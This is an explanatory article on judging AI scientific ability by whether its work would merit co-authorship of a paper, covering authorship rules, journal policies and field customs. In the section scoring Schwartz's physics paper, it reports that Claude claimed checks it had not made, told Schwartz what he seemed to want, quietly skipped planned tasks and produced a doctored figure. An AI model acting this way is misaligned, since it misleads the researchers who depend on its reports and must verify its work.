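# Contribution to a publishable paper as a test of AI scientific capability

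## From imitating conversation to contributing to a paper

The co-author standard measures an artificial intelligence (AI) system's scientific ability by whether its work on a research paper would have earned a human junior researcher co-authorship. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Fields Medal winner, has made versions of this comparison since 2023. The standard is one of several proposed replacements for Alan Turing's imitation game, the oldest test of machine intelligence.

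A graduate student is training for a research degree, usually a doctorate, under a senior researcher called an adviser. When they write a paper together, the adviser commonly picks the problem and suggests an approach. The student searches the earlier literature, does the calculations or experiments, reports back on what failed and drafts parts of the text. They then send the paper to a journal or conference, whose editors pass it to referees. Referees are experts in the subject, usually anonymous, who look for errors, judge whether the result is new and worth having, and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. A paper is publishable if referees judge it good enough. Referees miss mistakes and let through plenty of work that nobody uses, so a publishable paper may be wrong or unimportant.

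A model is the AI itself, a program such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that has learned from a vast amount of text how to answer requests. A harness is a more ordinary program that calls one or more models repeatedly to plan, attempt, check and revise a piece of work. A model that fails at a task in a single reply can succeed when a harness makes it look for its own errors.

### What the imitation game measures

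*Reading Turing in 2026* (Porcino, 2026) quotes Turing's 1950 description of his game. An interrogator sits in a room apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to say at the end which is which. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In the version most people now have in mind, a judge converses with one machine and one person and tries to pick out the person. In both versions, the score is the judge's error rate, and the rules don't require the answers to be true.

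Language models now imitate human conversation well. Holistic News' *When Machines Speak Like Us, What Becomes of Truth?* describes experiments at the University of California San Diego in which judges, after brief conversations, took language models for human more often than they took actual humans for human. These experiments tested the manner of the models' answers rather than their substance. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, Tao (2023) reported that GPT-4 could persuasively mimic an expert's answer in research mathematics, but that the answer often turned out to be nonsense on close inspection. This mimicry made the work harder to assess. Mathematicians can usually recognize a hopeless argument by its style, but Tao found style of little use in judging machine-written mathematics, which had to be read line by line to determine whether it had any substance.

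The game can also fail a machine that is good at science. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who built some of the first programs for expert reasoning, complained that Turing's judge has to combine every dimension of intelligence into one verdict on "humanness". In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a machine as good as Einstein at creating physical theories but very poor at ordinary language, which would fail the game.

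In the late 1960s, Feigenbaum worked on Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for how molecules break up inside a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances by weighing their fragments. The project led to a 1976 paper in the mainstream chemistry literature, which presented a previously unknown model of how one family of organic molecules fragments. According to Feigenbaum, chemists published it because it contributed to the theory. So a program contributed to a publishable paper half a century ago. Yet the expert programs of that era worked only in narrow domains, and none could have replaced a student. Contributing to a paper is too weak a test by itself, which is why the co-author standard also compares the AI with a human.

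Like Turing's test, the standard of contributing to a publishable paper judges what a machine produces and ignores the mechanism inside. But the machine no longer has to pass as human, because a proof is just as good when the referee knows that a machine found it.

### Tao's comparisons, 2023 to 2026

Tao's 2023 essay for a Microsoft-sponsored collection contains the forecast that later discussion keeps returning to. GPT-4's mathematics was often nonsense, but even the nonsense tended to mention relevant concepts, and an expert could sometimes rework it into a correct and original argument. Tao expected that "2026-level AI, when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author" in mathematics and many other fields. He was describing AI combined with formal proof verifiers (programs that check a proof step by step), internet search and symbolic algebra software, a condition that is easily lost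 when the forecast is quoted.

The comparison with a student came in September 2024, when OpenAI gave Tao early access to o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. He tried it on three tasks. One was a vaguely worded question that could be answered by finding the right known theorem. Earlier models had produced plausible nonsense, but o1 identified Cramér's theorem and gave a satisfactory answer. Another task was to start translating a result about prime numbers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model broke the problem up sensibly, but its code contained several mistakes.

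The third job was a hard problem in complex analysis. With a lot of hints and prodding, o1 reached a correct, well-written solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas and made some non-trivial errors. Tao wrote that the experience was roughly like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". He guessed that one or two more rounds of improvement might bring it to the level of a competent graduate student. The remark spread quickly, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) had quoted it by 15 September.

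Tao narrowed the comparison over the following weeks. He changed the wording to a "static simulation" of a graduate student and apologised for having suggested that students could be ranked on a single fixed scale of competence. He said that helping with an existing project is a relatively minor part of graduate study, and that a student who is weak at it may still become the better mathematician through qualities such as curiosity or independence. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024) reproduces his interview that October with Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic*, in which he restricted the comparison to the work of a research assistant and described trying to guide o1 through a problem he already knew how to solve. The model ignored his first hint, tried something that failed, apologised, followed instructions fairly well for a while and then got stuck again. A student may learn from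 failing at a task, but Tao had to start over with the model in a new session.

An adviser takes on a weak student partly as an investment, and some of what the student gets in return, perhaps including authorship, reflects that. A model's output has to be useful to the current paper. This difference matters to anyone who wants to use the comparison between students and models as a measurement.

In February 2026, again in *The Atlantic*, Tao said that mathematicians were using AI on a par with a junior human co-author. His 2023 forecast had not specified a rank. A month later he told a conference at IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, that the models were "ready for primetime" because they now saved more time than they wasted. This account, *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), comes from OpenAI, which sells such models, but it includes his criticisms.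 It lists the tasks Tao had begun to hand over: literature searches, code, figures, long routine calculations, and quick checks on whether an approach was worth pursuing. Tao regarded the models as useful assistants rather than peers, and found them weaker at producing deep original ideas. He also warned that they could write polished arguments that hid the weak step, much the same complaint he had made in 2023.

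Within the year, language models had outgrown the role of junior co-author in problem-solving. In September, 25 Fields Medallists signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to the declaration, language models had improved enough over the preceding few months to solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, which few junior co-authors do. But the signatories' main point was that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, and that advisers often choose students' problems for the skills they will develop. A month later, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences emphasised a different human role. According to its summary, quoted by Tao (2026) in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, people will remain essential for picking promising questions, providing key ideas and assessing whether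 AI-generated results are reliable.

The two documents are hard to reconcile on the question of ideas, because the medallists write of "AI-conceived ideas" as things that already exist and need mathematicians to develop them. Either way, a single academic rank no longer describes these systems well, because they can be far better than a student at proving things while people still dispute how good they are at choosing what to prove.

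### Other replacements for Turing's test

Feigenbaum kept Turing's hidden identities but made the test one of expert knowledge. A computer and a member of one of the US National Academies answer questions in the member's field. A second member from that field, who cannot see which is which, poses problems and asks for explanations and theories. The contest runs in three fields, and the machine succeeds if the judge in any one of them cannot reliably tell the two apart. Feigenbaum also suggested milestones at the level of a college major, a master's degree and a doctorate. This makes him an early user of the graduate student yardstick, which rates a machine by the stage of training at which a human would manage the same work. He recognized that a machine well beyond human level would be easy to identify, because it would offer theories no person had reached. The co-author standard does not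 limit the machine to human-level ability in this way.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to test AI by employment instead of conversation. His "employment test", quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, requires programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily hold and measures progress by the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably. The natural judge is whoever now decides whether a human does the job well enough. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers this test more demanding than a rival proposal that a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree. By comparison, the co-author standard covers a small part of one occupation.

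*Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to build an AI scientist that does highly autonomous research and makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. The system would have to choose its own topics, publish, and explain the value of its findings. It would also have to produce a continuous flow of discoveries rather than succeed once by luck. The Nobel committee is a mostly symbolic judge, and the challenge counts as practically met once the committee has to worry about confusion over who or what a potential laureate is.

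*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024) instead proposes testing whether a machine can repeat seven past discoveries. The machine gets data or a simulator, but no human writing that might reveal the answer. The discoveries include Kepler's laws from the positions of the planets, Maxwell's equations from simulated electrodynamics, and a sorting method that runs in expected time proportional to *n* log *n* for a list of *n* items. Passing a majority of the tests would show that the field is on the right track. No panel has to judge the importance of the results, because these discoveries are already known to be important.

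Yin's reason for using old discoveries is also an objection to the co-author standard. People will disagree about how important a new discovery is, and the amount of human involvement is hard to measure. Old discoveries avoid both problems, but Yin had to leave out chemistry, biology and geology, which need either contact with the physical world or background knowledge that could leak the answer. The machine is also cut off from all earlier literature, unlike any co-author.

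Last, Miller (2025) asks in *The Obverse-Turing Test* when a scientific contribution that involves AI should carry joint authorship. Miller's answer rests on time, intent and mutual trust, and proposes a form of co-authorship that people can test and document. The working paper lists ChatGPT as its second author. The test examines the collaboration and doesn't set the machine a task. This makes the choice of judge uncomfortable, because only the collaborators can vouch for their mutual trust, and they have a stake in the answer.

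### The standard as a procedure

Tao's comparison with a junior colleague was an expert's impression. To turn it into a test that would give two groups the same result, someone has to specify four things beforehand.

1. The contribution, meaning the part of a publishable paper that the AI has to supply. Proving a statement that somebody else wrote down is one candidate. Finding the statement is a different one.
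2. The human compared with. A first-year student and a newly qualified doctor of philosophy can both be junior authors, and nobody expects the same work from them.
3. The judge, who might be the researcher who worked with the AI, an outside specialist, or a referee who does not know that an AI was involved.
4. The rule for dividing credit between the AI and the people who steered it. Steering covers all human input during the work: choosing the problem, prompting, correcting errors and selecting among outputs.

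Tao's 2024 test of o1 on a complex analysis problem shows how much the result depends on these choices. The contribution was a written solution to a problem that was not the subject of a new paper. The human comparison was a graduate student working as a research assistant, with no year of study given. Tao judged the work and also supplied the hints, and he had no rule for discounting them. On the same transcript, o1 arguably passes if the required contribution is a correct write-up under close supervision, but fails if it is the key idea.

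Journals require every author to answer for a paper's correctness and honesty, which a program cannot do. The standard therefore leaves out accountability, which remains with the people on the paper, and is based on what the same work would have earned a human.

The division of credit is the hardest of the four parts to determine, and giving the AI more independence only partly helps. In an autonomous run, the system gets its task and no further human input, so there are no hints to discount when crediting the AI. But someone still chose the task, quite possibly because it looked like one a machine could do. Someone also wrote the harness, and if that person was an expert who built in a good plan of attack, the system started with advice that a student would have received from an adviser along the way.

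## What earns a place among the authors

Anyone who applies the co-author standard has to know how much work makes a person an author. The best-known written rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and some publishers adopt them outright, as in BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship*. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet all four of these criteria:

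1. Making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approving the final version.
4. Agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means seeing that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

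The first criterion concerns contribution, and drafting is also a contribution. The fourth concerns accountability, and approval belongs with it because an author who has approved a text can't easily disown it later.

No one earns authorship solely by raising money, providing general supervision of a research group, giving administrative support, editing language or proofreading. People who did only these things belong in the acknowledgements. A chatbot that only polished the English therefore fails the co-author standard, as a human copy-editor would.

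It is less clear how much of the right kind of work is enough. ICMJE asks for a "substantial" contribution without giving an amount, and leaves the decision to the people who did the work. If they cannot agree, their institution investigates, and editors do not settle the dispute. There is no official scale that a tester could apply to a machine.

ICMJE says that everyone who meets the first criterion should have the opportunity to take part in drafting, review and approval. Otherwise, a professor could keep a student off a paper by never showing them the draft, so that the student failed the second and third criteria. A substantial contribution therefore earns a person an invitation to take part in those later steps. The co-author standard can be put the same way: an AI meets it if its work would have earned a person that invitation.

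A second scheme, the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), describes the work in finer detail, with 14 roles that authors use to state who did what. According to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, it became an official American standard in 2022 and was meant to complement authorship. The roles run from having the idea to revising the text, and none requires anyone to answer for the paper. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* states that the scheme "is not designed to determine authorship". The scheme sets no minimum number of roles, and one of the 14 is obtaining funding, which does not earn authorship by itself under the medical editors' rules.

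### Why journals bar AI from authorship

arXiv is a public server where researchers post papers, often before any journal has refereed them. Within months of ChatGPT's release, its leaders and advisers decided that a chatbot could not be an author. infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023) quotes their two reasons: a program cannot take responsibility for a paper's contents, and it cannot agree to arXiv's terms and conditions. The journal *Nature* announced the same ban that January, also on grounds of responsibility.

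The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) holds that chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It wants authors to disclose any AI use and to check the output themselves. In January 2026, the committee expanded this guidance in a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026), where it also tells authors not to cite an AI as an author.

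Everyone who signs an arXiv paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however the text was produced. CERN Courier adds that arXiv typically holds co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. In May 2026 arXiv introduced a penalty, which Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes as a one-year ban for authors when arXiv finds "incontrovertible evidence" of faults such as references invented by AI. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Such a penalty works by threatening a person's career, so imposing it on a model would achieve little.

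None of these reasons concerns the quality of the AI's work. *The sounds of science*, a 2019 physics paper that predates capable chatbots, observed that co-authorship brings a person recognition, promotion and future funding, and also shows whom to blame if the work is flawed. It concluded that listing an AI was "not meaningful" for the time being. An AI that cannot benefit from rewards or bear blame can still have done work that would put a human on the author list.

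Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wanted to list Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, as co-author of a paper, but arXiv's policy forbade it. In an account published by Anthropic, he called the argument about responsibility "a good point", but replied that graduate students are often authors of papers they cannot fully understand. He wrote that their responsibility is only implicit, and that everyone knows a mistake is really the fault of the principal investigator, the senior researcher in charge.

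The philosopher Levy made a similar argument in 2025. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), Levy argued that large collaborations often have no human who can answer for the whole paper, so an AI's inability to do so is a weak reason to exclude it. As one option, Levy considers making each contributor responsible only for their own part.

Schwartz's reply works well against arXiv's rule, which makes a second-year student responsible for every line. It is weaker against the rule of the medical editors, who ask each author to make sure that questions get resolved, to know which co-author is responsible for which part, and to have confidence in the others' integrity. A student can do this without following every calculation. They can find their notes a year later or admit a mistake, and they risk consequences if they hide one.

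*When disclosure rules are not enough* proposes that contributors should be able to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own contribution. The proposal applies to people who use AI, but a tester could also question a machine about its claims, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The usual split between contribution and accountability obscures this because it groups the ability to defend a claim with taking the blame, which is a social position that a model cannot gain by improving.

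### Scoring one physics paper

The paper that Schwartz wanted Claude's name on is unusually explicit about who did what. That paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), studies the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The usual approximations break down when the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris, is around 3/4, and the paper supplies a prediction that holds there. Claude did the work in two weeks, and Schwartz guided it only through text prompts.

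Schwartz is the sole author, and the title page names Claude Opus 4.5 separately as "AI research assistant". According to the contributions statement, Schwartz conceived and directed the project, guided the AI assistants and validated the calculations. Claude performed "all calculations", including the derivation of the central theorem. It also ran the simulations, did the numerical analysis, made the figures and prepared the manuscript. Schwartz takes full responsibility for the content.

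Claude meets the first of the medical editors' criteria. Schwartz conceived the project, but analysis also satisfies the criterion, and Claude did that by deriving and simulating the result. Claude meets the second criterion by drafting the paper.

Claude does not meet the third criterion, because Schwartz alone approved the final version. He could have prompted Claude to approve it too, but its approval would have meant little. Schwartz found that Claude would say it had verified results it had not checked, and that under pressure it tended to give whatever answer he seemed to want. Claude also does not meet the fourth criterion, since only Schwartz can take responsibility for the paper. A student who had made the same contributions would have been entitled to help approve the final version, and could then have accepted a share of the responsibility.

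The CRediT roles give a more mixed result. In the table, "disputed" means that Claude did some of the work, but Schwartz's own account gives a reason to withhold full credit.

| CRediT role | What it covers | Claude | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall research goals | Unmet | Schwartz conceived the project |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data and code | Disputed | Claude kept organised notes, but left results from them out of the draft |
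| Formal analysis | Applying mathematical or computational techniques | Met | Claude did most of the derivations |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining money for the project | Unmet | Schwartz had the grant support |
| Investigation | Performing experiments or collecting data | Met | Claude ran the simulations |
| Methodology | Designing methods and creating models | Disputed | Claude derived the central formula, but only after Schwartz found the fault in an earlier version |
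| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | Disputed | Claude broke the plan into 102 tasks, then skipped some until Schwartz noticed |
| Resources | Providing materials, instruments or computing | Unmet | Claude used computing resources and provided none |
| Software | Writing and testing code | Met | Claude wrote the analysis scripts |
| Supervision | Oversight, leadership and mentoring | Unmet | Schwartz directed the project |
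| Validation | Verifying the results | Disputed | Claude ran the checks Schwartz asked for, but also reported checks it had not made |
| Visualization | Preparing figures | Met | Claude made the figures, though Schwartz had to reject a doctored one |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first version | Met | Claude wrote it |
| Writing – review & editing | Critical review and revision | Disputed | Claude revised the text through more than 110 drafts, largely at Schwartz's direction |

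That makes five roles met, five disputed and four unmet. In a comparison with a student, the disputed roles matter more than the unmet ones, because students rarely bring in the money or supervise the project, and a junior student usually gets the problem from an adviser.

Methodology is the hardest to score. The paper depends on a factorization formula, which splits a difficult calculation into parts that can be worked out separately. Claude's first formula was wrong because Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to find the error. He then told Claude in two sentences that one part was wrong and had to be derived from first principles, and Claude produced the correct version. An adviser who gave a student this help would normally still keep the student's name on the paper. But without Schwartz's work, the central formula and everything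 that followed from it would have been wrong.

The statement is also not quite accurate. It credits Claude with all the calculations, but by Schwartz's account OpenAI's GPT solved the hardest integral and Claude incorporated the solution. In the paper, Schwartz thanks GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini for "helpful contributions" without saying what they were. He had no obvious motive to mislead and published the fuller story himself. But contribution statements are short, and a tester who scored the AI from this one alone would have credited Claude with another model's work.

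### Credit for causing a discovery

Counting roles treats making the figures as equal to finding the central formula. Ross King, who developed Adam, a robot that tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, argues instead in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that credit should follow "causal intellectual contribution", regardless of who wrote the paper. An AI should get substantive credit when there is evidence that it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, produced the central interpretation, and contributed something without which the discovery would probably not have happened.

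Claude does not clearly meet King's conditions for credit. Schwartz deliberately chose a question he was confident he could answer himself, so the discovery did not depend on Claude's ability. It may have depended on Claude's speed, because Schwartz says such a paper usually takes a year. However, most second-year students would fail King's conditions too, because being credited with a discovery requires a good deal more than being a junior co-author.

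A software project supervised by a physicist leads to a similar rule. An AI agent (a model that carries out a long task in steps) did most of the coding and debugging, and the physicist intervened at a few points. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) credits the physicist with all the decisive judgements and singles out three: redesigning the program's architecture, rejecting a calibration patch and identifying the correct formula. It argues that credit should reflect "irreplaceability, not volume", because no agent in the study could have made those three interventions, whereas any capable coding agent could have fixed the bugs.

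Under this rule, many junior authors would deserve less credit because another competent student could often have done their work, but nobody removes their names for that reason. Irreplaceability also changes with the technology. If next year's agent can spot the wrong formula, the same intervention by the physicist would count for less.

*Physics Is All You Need?* also says the agent lacked a graduate student's "explanatory agency", by which it means asking, unprompted, whether the whole approach is right and then defending the answer under scrutiny. Claude's trouble with the factorization formula fits the description, since Claude fixed the error once Schwartz had pointed to it but did not find it by itself.

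All these schemes depend on good records. King wants scientists to preserve the prompts, intermediate hypotheses, model outputs and human interventions, because otherwise a human discovery that a machine has reworded may look like the machine's own. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers declare AI contributions under standard headings such as hypothesis suggestion, experimental design and data analysis, with a specified human responsible for verifying each one. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that existing role lists will need extending, since a discovery may come from many agents at several institutions. It also proposes recognising new kinds of human work, such as overseeing models and designing prompts.

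### The demand that authors explain their results

Mathematicians have begun to ask more of human authors. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The talk must be correct and properly credit earlier work. On this view, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has checked every step.

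Tao's reason is that solving a problem is the first stage of a longer process. Someone has to verify the solution and write it up so that others can follow it. The community then has to digest and accept it, and eventually work it into the standard theory of the subject. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up waiting for the later stages. He points to a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which already has dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. In several cases, the submitters said they were not qualified to vouch for the proofs.

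STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has turned a similar idea into a rule. For the 2027 conference, each submission must come with a video in which an author explains the work. In its 2026 statement, *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says it introduced the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and referees may still use AI.

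These requirements change what counts as publishable, and therefore the co-author standard. An AI could supply a correct proof of an important theorem and still have no publishable paper because its human partner could not follow the argument, whereas a student who had found the proof would normally give the talk. The AI's test result would depend partly on whom it was paired with.

A tester could make the comparison fairer by asking whether the AI can teach its result to the person who has to present it. King revives a 1988 idea from the computer scientist Donald Michie that would make this measurable. Michie called a program an "ultra-strong" learner if people performed better after it taught them what it had learned than after studying only the data. King describes a 2018 experiment in which participants could not reliably work out a relationship from examples, but could apply it to new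 cases once they had the definition a program had learned. A tester could try the same with a proof by giving a mathematician only the AI's write-up and seeing whether they could then give Tao's talk.

Current models might do badly at this. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ones. They can also be too polished to show readers where to slow down. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma.

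Tao's essay also quotes the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans. That goes further than arXiv's stated reasons for its ban, which concern only responsibility and consent. It also conflicts with King, who would credit a machine when the evidence supports it.

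### Guests, ghosts and a cat

Human author lists do not follow the rules very closely either. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used this to argue for AI co-authorship in *When Should Co-Authorship Be Given to AI?*, a paper that is mostly a prank. Its listed authors are the early language model GPT-2, the reference manager EndNote, Microsoft's spellchecker and Yampolskiy himself. He points out that a cat was an author of a physics paper in 1975 and a dog of an immunology paper in 1978, and that some human co-authors have contributed far less than a program might.

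According to the contributions statement, GPT-2 wrote the paper. Most of the text is nonsense, including a passage about superintelligent beings who created the Earth, and the paper is described in its acknowledgements as a "honeypot" for careless researchers. If authorship depended on the amount of text written, GPT-2 would be the lead author, even though the paper contains hardly any argument. Proofreading, which was the spellchecker's contribution, would not qualify a human as an author either. The remark about undeserving human authors is the part worth taking seriously.

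Researchers who study publishing distinguish two ways that author lists break the rules. Guest authors, also called honorary authors, are listed without having done enough to qualify. They might be the head of a department, or someone famous whose name makes acceptance more likely. Ghost authors did enough to qualify but are not listed, like a professional writer whom a drug company pays to draft an article.

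Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011), in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, surveyed 896 corresponding authors whose articles appeared in six leading medical journals in 2008, and 630 replied. About 21% of the articles had a guest author, a ghost author or both, down from 29% for articles published in 1996. 17.6% of the articles listed a guest author, and 7.9% left out a ghost author. Of the original research reports, 25% listed a guest author.

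These are shares of articles, so the share of individual authors who did not deserve their place is smaller. But the respondents were describing their own papers and had some reason to understate the problem. All six journals were also prominent in a field with explicit written criteria, so the figures are weak evidence about authorship where the rules are looser.

Actual author lists are therefore a poor standard for judging AI. If an AI only had to match the least that any listed author has contributed, a program that did nothing would pass, because guest authors sometimes do nothing and a cat has been listed as an author. Ghost authorship causes the opposite error. People who drafted an article and analysed its data are sometimes left off the list, so a tester who relied on published lists would conclude that this work was not enough. The tester should instead ask whether a person who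 did the same work would qualify under the written criteria. A tester could describe the work to experienced researchers without saying who or what did it, and ask them whether it deserved authorship.

Under the current bans on AI authorship, an AI that has done an author's share of the work is rather like a ghost author. But journals tell authors to disclose the AI's part, whereas ghost authorship usually depends on concealment. If researchers comply, the record of what AI contributed to papers could be more reliable than the record of what people contributed.

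## How authorship standards differ between disciplines

The medical editors wrote their criteria for medical journals. Other disciplines have their own customs, many unwritten, so work that makes a student an author in one department may only be acknowledged in another. Hausfeld (2026) adds in *Who gets credit for research?* that research teams negotiate authorship among themselves, and that unclear standards combined with differences in power cause problems, especially for women.

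*Intellectual contributions meriting authorship* (Patience, Galli and colleagues, 2019) surveyed corresponding authors of highly cited papers in 235 subject categories and kept 5,781 replies. Respondents rated how often each of 25 research tasks was enough for authorship, provided the person also approved the paper and agreed to be accountable for it. The scale ran from 0 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). Across all fields, a major role in drafting averaged 3.7, interpreting results 3.6, analysing data 3.3, proposing ideas 2.8 and troubleshooting mechanical failures 0.7.

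Adding up the 25 scores gives a rough measure, out of 100, of how generous a field is with authorship. Physicists averaged 59, medical researchers 55, computer scientists 54, mathematicians 49, economists and business researchers 47, psychologists 46 and philosophers 38. The low scores are the least reliable, because only 69 mathematicians and 38 philosophers took part, and researchers in the less experimental fields complained that many questions, particularly those about equipment, did not apply to them. About one in ten people invited replied. People in the same field with the same experience often gave opposite answers, so a field's average doesn't predict what a particular adviser will do.

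*A Systematic Review of Research on the Meaning, Ethics and Practices* (Marušić, Bošnjak and Jerončić, 2011) covers 118 studies of authorship, most of them in health research and the social sciences. Researchers in every discipline studied tended to rank designing the research and writing the paper as the strongest claims to authorship. They agreed less about which single contribution would be enough. Psychologists most often chose selecting the statistical method and analysing the data (55%), while nursing professionals most often chose drafting the manuscript (53%). At one medical school, 92% of researchers chose giving statistical advice throughout a project. These surveys asked different questions in different decades, so some of the variation may come from the wording.

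### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Pure mathematicians mostly work alone or in small groups. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), the ideas in joint research grow out of discussions among all the partners, so nobody can separate their contributions afterwards. Mathematicians therefore tend to list authors alphabetically, and "first author" has no agreed meaning. The society found that almost 60% of joint papers from 2009 to 2013 listed authors alphabetically, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two names fall into alphabetical order half the time by chance. The society notes that areas of mathematics close to other sciences may share some of those sciences' customs.

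The best-known statement of the mathematical attitude comes from G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, who wrote about 100 papers together at Cambridge in the early twentieth century. Tavaré (2026), in *How to Collaborate*, lists their four rules:

1. It does not matter whether what they write to each other is right or wrong.
2. Neither has to read or answer the other's letters.
3. They should preferably not think about the same detail at the same time.
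4. It does not matter if one of them contributes nothing to a paper that carries both names.

Tavaré reads the fourth rule as a way to avoid squabbles, and notes that modern critics say it encourages gift authorship. The rule credits each paper to the partnership, so a tester could not learn from any single paper what either man had done. The European Mathematical Society's current *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) is stricter. It says that each co-author should have contributed significantly to the research, without defining "significantly", and that everyone who did so should be named.

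A contribution in mathematics can consist entirely of ideas. *Hardy Littlewood Rules for Mathematical Collaboration* quotes someone who complained that a partner would "contribute ideas and ideas only" and leave all the tedious work to them. The person complaining still acknowledged a "huge debt" to this partner. A student who did only the tedious work would have a much weaker claim to authorship.

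A mathematics student who publishes from a doctoral thesis usually has to find the proofs and write them up, and often appears as the only author. In its *Comments on the EMS Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2017), the European Mathematical Society's ethics committee lists what a supervisor can do without becoming an author: suggest a research area, point out open questions, discuss methods and possible routes to a solution, comment on partial solutions, and read drafts. The American Mathematical Society says that joint publication of thesis work is uncommon even when the adviser has made a substantial contribution.

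The co-author standard can therefore understate an AI's contribution by treating it as a junior co-author. Suppose a mathematician gives an AI an open problem, discusses approaches with it and comments on its drafts, while the AI finds the proof. A student in the AI's place would be the sole author by the custom for theses, and the mathematician would appear in the acknowledgements.

Theoretical computer scientists also prove theorems and usually list authors alphabetically. A student becomes an author by contributing to the main argument, and STOC 2027 also requires at least one author to explain the work on video. The author list can still omit people who did the work. *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, describes a hypothetical case in which two professors prove a theorem, have their graduate student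 write it up, and leave their own names off to help the student's career. A tester who treated that paper as an example of student research would set the standard far too high.

*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), from the same blog, Computational Complexity, gives a thought experiment in which a researcher and a student write a paper together by email. They put in equal effort, so both will be authors. The researcher then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The post concludes that the student should be removed as an author, but that publishing the paper under one name would feel strange. ChatGPT meets the co-author standard in this case, because the researcher judged its work worthy of authorship while believing that the student had done it.

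### Machine learning and particle physics

Author order is more informative in machine learning. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) calls a field's custom contribution-sensitive if the order of names signals who contributed most, and contribution-insensitive if it does not, as with alphabetical lists. Machine learning papers usually follow a contribution-sensitive custom. The first author, often a doctoral student, implements the method, runs most of the experiments and writes most of the draft. The last author is usually the adviser, and students listed between them may have run one set of experiments or built one dataset.

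*Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) tested this difference using the source files of papers on arXiv. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting language that lets them define their own shorthand commands, called macros. They reuse these macros across papers, which gives a clue to who wrote what. In 76,749 computer science papers, the estimated contribution fell steeply from the first author to later ones. It stayed fairly flat in 1,194 economics papers, where authors are commonly listed alphabetically.

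Macros show who typed the text but not who had the idea or ran the experiments, and the computer science sample was not limited to machine learning. The result still matters for the co-author standard, because "a place among the authors" covers a wide range of work in this field. An AI that ran one set of comparisons might match a student listed fifth, who did far less than the first author, so testers should say which position they mean.

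In experimental particle physics, being an author has almost no link to having worked on a particular paper. According to Patience and colleagues, papers in the field routinely have close to 3,000 authors, and the record is 5,154. A student typically qualifies as an author by doing a period of service work for the experiment, such as calibrating part of a detector or maintaining shared software. The student's name then goes on the collaboration's papers, including those about measurements the student had no part in.

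*Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) notes that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does not distinguish between scientific and non-scientific contributions in giving credit. This is reasonable, because nobody could measure anything without the people who built the detector. But Marušić and colleagues found that the practice leaves young physicists struggling to get individual recognition. The co-author standard means little at CERN, because authorship depends on belonging to the collaboration and only loosely on what someone did for the paper.

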